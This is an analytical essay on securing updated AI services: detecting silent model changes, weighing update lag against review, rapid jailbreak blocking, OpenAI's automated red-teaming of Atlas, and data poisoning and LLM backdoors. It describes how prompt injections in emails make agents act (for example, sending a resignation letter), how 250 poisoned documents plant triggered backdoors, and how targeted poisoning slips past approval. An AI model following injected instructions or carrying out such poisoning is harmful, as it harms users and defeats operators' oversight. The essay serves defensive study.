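Customers who build on a hosted model often choose a named version, expecting it to stay the same. The provider may still change the model, its standing instructions or the hardware it runs on without telling them.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 hosted model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the services and 7 of the providers. They sent each service the letter "x" and requested one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over repeated requests. In experiments on small open models, the test could detect a single step of further training.

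Hourly checks of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without them. The researchers look for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these borderline prompts can produce either one. Even a tiny change to the model can alter how often each token appears. The researchers found such prompts for most of the services they tested, and their method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only the model's output.

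Some changes are accidents that the provider overlooks. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs affected 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak, yet went undetected for weeks.

These methods show that something has changed, but not whether the service has got worse. A customer that gets an alarm should rerun the full release tests, because the earlier results may no longer apply. If the service fails, the customer can restore its own prompts, rules and thresholds, but not the provider's old model. To stop using the changed model, it needs an alternative that has already passed its release gate, such as an open-weight model on its own servers. A second hosted model could also keep the service running, but its provider could change it without notice.

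## Whether approved updates can hold off opponents

Every check on a candidate update takes time. If the only risk is an accidental fault, waiting does little more than delay an improvement. But an attack keeps doing damage until the operator releases a version that handles it, so the operator has to weigh that damage against the risk of releasing a bad version.

### A simple model of how long to wait

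The following model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a new attack does d units of damage per hour and the operator releases an update after L hours, the update lag. A bad version would cost H, and the chance of releasing one, q(L), falls as the operator spends longer on checks. The expected loss per attack is

dL + q(L)H.

Suppose also that the chance falls exponentially:

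q(L) = q₀ exp(−L/t).

Here q₀ is the chance of releasing a bad version with no checks at all, and every t hours of checking cuts the chance to 37 per cent of what it was. Another hour of checks is worthwhile as long as it lowers the expected cost of a bad version by more than d. The best lag is therefore

L = t ln(q₀H / (dt)),

provided that q₀H is greater than dt. Otherwise the operator should release the update immediately.

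With d = 1, q₀ = 0.2, H = 1,000 and t = 12 hours, the best lag is about 34 hours. If the attack does damage ten times faster, the best lag falls to about 6 hours.

| Update lag | Chance of a bad version | Expected loss, d = 1 | Expected loss, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 200 | 200 |
| 6 hours | 12% | 127 | 181 |
| 12 hours | 7% | 86 | 194 |
| 34 hours | 1.2% | 46 | 352 |
| 1 week | Almost 0 | 168 | 1,680 |

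Against the faster attack, even the best lag is only slightly better than releasing the update unchecked. The operator gains more from improving its tools than from choosing the lag well. If better tests halved t to 6 hours, the lowest expected loss from the faster attack would fall from 181 to 132. If reliable rollback cut H to 100, the best lag for the slower attack would fall from 34 hours to 6, and the expected loss from 46 to 18.

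The model leaves out the time engineers need to notice an attack, collect examples and train a candidate update before they can check anything. That time adds to the loss, though it doesn't change how long they should then spend on checks. The model also doesn't account for the fact that damage rarely stays constant, because scammers copy tricks that work, or for the chance that the update won't stop the attack. Repeating the same checks won't catch some faults, so q(L) may level off well above zero, and opponents can raise q₀ by tampering with the training data. The operator also has to decide without knowing most of these numbers.

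### Blocking jailbreaks after a few examples

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. Developers have not built a model that resists every jailbreak, and people have publicly broken some leading defences within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore propose watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each whole family of similar ones after seeing a few examples.

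The researchers tested this with six attack strategies against three language models, each behind a guardrail, a smaller model that screens incoming prompts. They gave each defence a few successful jailbreaks, then tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies and on altered variants it had not been given. They also counted how often the system refused ordinary requests.

All five defences used a language model to write imitations of each observed jailbreak, aimed at other harmful topics. The best defence retrained the guardrail on these imitations. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6 per cent and of the unseen variants by 93.6 per cent. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12 per cent without imitations and about 1.3 per cent with up to 1,000 per strategy. Refusals of ordinary requests hardly rose, probably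 partly because the harmless prompts used in training came from the same collection as those in the test.

The benchmark measures speed in examples, not hours, and it assumes that somebody can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm. If a single answer could help someone cause a disaster, the patch would come too late. Attackers who know how the defence learns may also find ways around it.

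Later systems adapt quickly too. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that its guardrail reached its best performance against new jailbreaks in a median of 2 update steps, though some attacks took as many as 38.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report how long it takes to update a guardrail in commercial use. Several of them work at Sangfor, which sells the guardrail. Its security staff spend about 2 hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. Programs then write about 4,000 training examples in 5 hours, check them in 3 and train the model in 6. The whole update takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the model needs a further stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little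 training data, and staff took over.

People account for only 2 of the 16 hours in each round of this loop, so removing that time would shorten a round by an eighth. However, the 16 hours exclude the time before anyone notices the threat, and noticing can be the hardest part. When Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on six of the same threats, its detector never reacted to two kinds of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary, so AdaptiveGuard never adapted to them.

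Sangfor uses an automatic test to decide whether a candidate update is ready. The candidate must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, on a measure that counts both missed threats and false alarms, and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. Losses are measured against the version in service, so they could add up over successive updates, although the score on the first threat barely changed over the next five rounds. Ming and colleagues list only two points at which people act, when confirming a threat and when taking over after the loop fails. They also mention a release review but do not describe it.

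### OpenAI's loop for its browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser in which an AI agent can read pages, click and type for the user. Its main security problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes how the company looks for such attacks and trains the agent to resist them.

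OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker. Before settling on an attack, the model tries it in a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so the company's attacker has an advantage over them. In one attack the model found, an email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter.

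Engineers then train new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed. OpenAI had already sent one such version to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around the model. It did not disclose how long it took to go from discovering the attacks to releasing the new version, who approved that version, what tests it had to pass or whether it was released in stages. Outsiders therefore can't work out how far updates lag behind attacks or judge how well updates are checked before release.

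Finding attacks internally reduces the pressure to hurry. In the model above, d is zero until an opponent finds the same attack, so the company has time for a careful review. The difficult trade-off remains for attacks that outsiders discover first. OpenAI plans to feed those attacks into the same loop.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger automated attacker. The attacker found successful attacks on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84 per cent of test scenarios, while human testers did so in 13 per cent. OpenAI has used earlier attackers of this kind to train every production model since GPT-5.3, and it used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the best production model of four months earlier.

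GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's own direct injections, but that figure measures resistance to the attacker the model trained against. Even at that rate, about five of 10,000 attempts would succeed. The July account again omits the update lag and who approved the updates. Its reported gains came with new models, which suggests that this part of the loop takes weeks or months.

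Security researcher Charlie Eriksen doubts that automated attackers solve the underlying problem, Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. He argues that they can catch obvious failures, but that agents need much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI itself expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* reports a similar warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In June 2026, researchers still bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

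Eriksen's objection supports using fixed permissions alongside updates. In Atlas's logged-out mode, for example, the agent has no access to the user's accounts. An injection can still mislead the agent, but the agent can't send email from those accounts, whichever version of the model is running.

### Fast rules and slow weights

Operators can also respond at two speeds. Staff can change rules, thresholds and blocklists immediately within pre-approved limits, while new weights and objectives wait for review. This applies Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions to the update loop. For the scam filter, the limits might look like this:

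| Change | When it takes effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block a web address or phone number | Immediately | Expires after a week unless an approver renews it |
| Send posts containing a certain phrase to reviewers | Immediately | At most 10,000 extra posts a day |
| Lower the score at which posts go to reviewers | After a ten-minute trial on a small share of posts | Counts towards the same 10,000 |
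| Retrain the weights | After tests and approval | Same objective, inputs and outputs |
| Change the objective or permissions | After two people approve | No advance permission |

A partly effective rule can still greatly reduce losses. Suppose a rule stops 80 per cent of the faster attack in the model, cutting the damage from 10 units per hour to 2. The best lag for the retrained version rises from 6 hours to 25, which gives the platform more time to check the new weights, and the expected loss falls from 181 to 75.

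The rule may not stay that effective for long. Peng and colleagues tested a defence in which a language model wrote text-matching rules. After a single example of each strategy, these rules cut the success of similar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on unseen variants than the retrained guardrail did. Ming and colleagues likewise point out that a truly new form of attack matches none of the operator's accumulated rules. Scammers who notice that the platform is holding back posts with a certain phrase will reword their posts.

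Some attacks require updates beyond the approved limits from the start. Scammers might copy the wording of honest sellers so closely that any rule catching the scams would also catch 40,000 honest posts a day, when reviewers can handle only 10,000 more. Catching scams in audio would require the filter to take audio as input, which it doesn't. Staff then need a fallback that is already approved, such as a one-day delay on posts from new accounts that contain links. If that isn't enough, a named person on call has to decide whether to exceed the limits or accept the losses until the review is finished.

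Rules also need checks, because they take effect everywhere at once. CrowdStrike's faulty update went out through its channel for fast updates. The ten-minute trial in the table would catch a threshold that sends half of all posts to reviewers, and the expiry date stops emergency rules from piling up after people have forgotten why they exist.

Opponents can also trick defenders into adopting a harmful rule. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on Autograph, which wrote blocking rules from the traffic of computers that seemed to have a virus. Researchers made one computer look infected, then had it send traffic resembling legitimate requests. Autograph learned to block the legitimate requests too. On the platform, a scammer could put an honest competitor's phone number in hundreds of scam posts to get staff to block it.

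### How opponents can poison the training data

A model that never changes has gaps that opponents can find. If a model learns from data that opponents can influence, they may also be able to create gaps. Huang and colleagues warn that repeated retraining can turn a weak attack into a strong one.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that looks for sudden floods of traffic in a large network. Engineers retrain such detectors regularly, often weekly, on recent traffic after removing everything the current detector flagged. An opponent planning a flood can add extra traffic beforehand so that the detector learns to treat large swings as normal. In one experiment, extra traffic averaging 10 per cent raised the share of later floods that escaped detection from 3.67 to 28 per cent.

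In that experiment, the opponent poisoned a single week. In the gradual version, called Boiling Frog, the opponent starts with very little extra traffic and adds more each week. Each new detector accepts slightly more than the last, so the removal step lets more of the poison through. At 15 per cent growth a week, the extra traffic doubles in about five weeks, and at 5 per cent in about fourteen. Both rates made the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks. A rate of 1 per cent took far longer but was harder to notice.

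The researchers used simulated traffic for the gradual attack because their real traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently. Such changes also make it hard for defenders to tell poisoning from ordinary drift.

One defence is to use statistics that a few extreme values can't move far. Changing the 14 in 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 to 100 raises the mean from 12 to 29.2 but leaves the median at 12. Rubinstein and colleagues rebuilt the detector on measures like the median. Poisoning then had little effect, and without poisoning the new detector did about as well as the old one.

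Another defence is to keep all the old data. Suppose a detector represents normal behaviour by the average of its past examples and accepts new ones within a distance r of that average. If it has n examples, one more can move the average by at most about r/n. Moving it a distance D therefore takes about

N = n(exp(D/r) − 1)

poisoned examples. With 10,000 examples to start with, moving the average by 3r takes about 190,000. If the detector forgot one old example for each new one, about 30,000 could be enough. But Huang and colleagues point out the price of never forgetting, which is that the detector also becomes slower to follow honest changes. An operator that keeps more history to resist poisoning gives up some of the adaptation that retraining was meant to provide.

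#### When correct labels still do harm

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an email filter that learns how often each word appears in spam. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. When the recipient correctly labels them as spam, the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to filter out legitimate email. Accurate human labelling therefore doesn't prevent the attack. When these messages made up 1 per cent of the training set, the filter was too inaccurate to be useful to most users.

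The attack messages were at least conspicuously long. When they made up 2 per cent of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail, so a limit on message length would have made the attack harder.

A second attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam containing words that the bid was likely to use. Guessing 30 per cent of the words was enough to change the filter's decision on 60 per cent of the target messages.

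Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that rejects harmful training examples. It trains a small filter with and without each new message, compares the results on a sample of other mail and discards the message if it makes the filter much worse. This caught every message in the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't distinguish the targeted attack from ordinary spam, because that attack would affect only a future email that wasn't in the sample. Training two filters for each message is practical only when training takes very little compute, which rules it out for a large language model.

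Opponents can sometimes make a model misbehave without waiting for it to be retrained. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, so the episode is better evidence of the need to check what a chatbot publishes than of how quickly people can retrain one.

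#### A backdoor from 250 documents

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents pairing a trigger with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally.

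The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack, which depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest dataset, so an operator watching for an unusual percentage of suspicious data would miss them.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. But success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned existing models to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. These models still refused harmful requests without the trigger. In a related experiment, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly.

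### Whether approval catches poisoning

Approval can catch poisoning that makes a candidate update perform worse on its release tests. For example, a filter poisoned by the broad attack on SpamBayes would fail any test that counts how many legitimate messages it blocks. A targeted attack or a backdoor is much harder to catch, because the candidate does well on everything except the cases the opponent chose. Souly and colleagues note that typical evaluations can miss backdoors for this reason. A human approver who reads the same test report would miss them too.

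Averages can hide a targeted attack even when the tests include it. The network in the flood experiments had 144 routes, and the opponent needed to make the detector miss floods on only one. If operators sent a simulated flood along every route, missing every flood on that one route would lower the average detection rate by only 0.7 percentage points, so the approver should see the result for each route.

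Reading the training data works better for a small service than for a large model. Suppose 250 of the 50,000 examples in a month's batch are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random will almost certainly see at least one, and about five on average. In the largest dataset used by Souly and colleagues, a reviewer who read 10,000 random documents would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing one, assuming the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones. A reviewer may also see a poisoned example without recognising it, particularly if its label is correct.

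Requiring approval slows gradual poisoning if it makes retraining less frequent. An attack that needs 20 retrainings takes 20 weeks if the model is retrained weekly and about 20 months if it is retrained monthly, which gives investigators more time to notice it. But the service also adapts more slowly, and approval doesn't slow a backdoor that needs only one poisoned batch.

People may do more good by deciding which data enter the loop. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks that refreshes its knowledge weekly or monthly without human intervention, choosing public datasets partly by their popularity. An opponent could publish a misleading dataset and try to inflate its popularity. Sangfor instead has staff confirm each threat before its system generates training data. Ming and colleagues say they deliberately keep this step, although it takes time, because it keeps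 the examples clean and makes the loop hard to poison. They do not report testing this claim with a poisoning attack, but the roughly 30 examples are few enough for a person to read carefully. A mistake at that stage would matter because the system turns those examples into thousands more.

The scam-filter platform could also hold user-reported posts for two weeks before training on them, so that investigators have time to find groups of fake accounts. Even against the slower attack in the model, that delay would allow 336 units of damage, compared with the 46 expected at the best lag. The platform could avoid most of this damage by training immediately on examples its own staff had found and checked, and delaying only the user reports.
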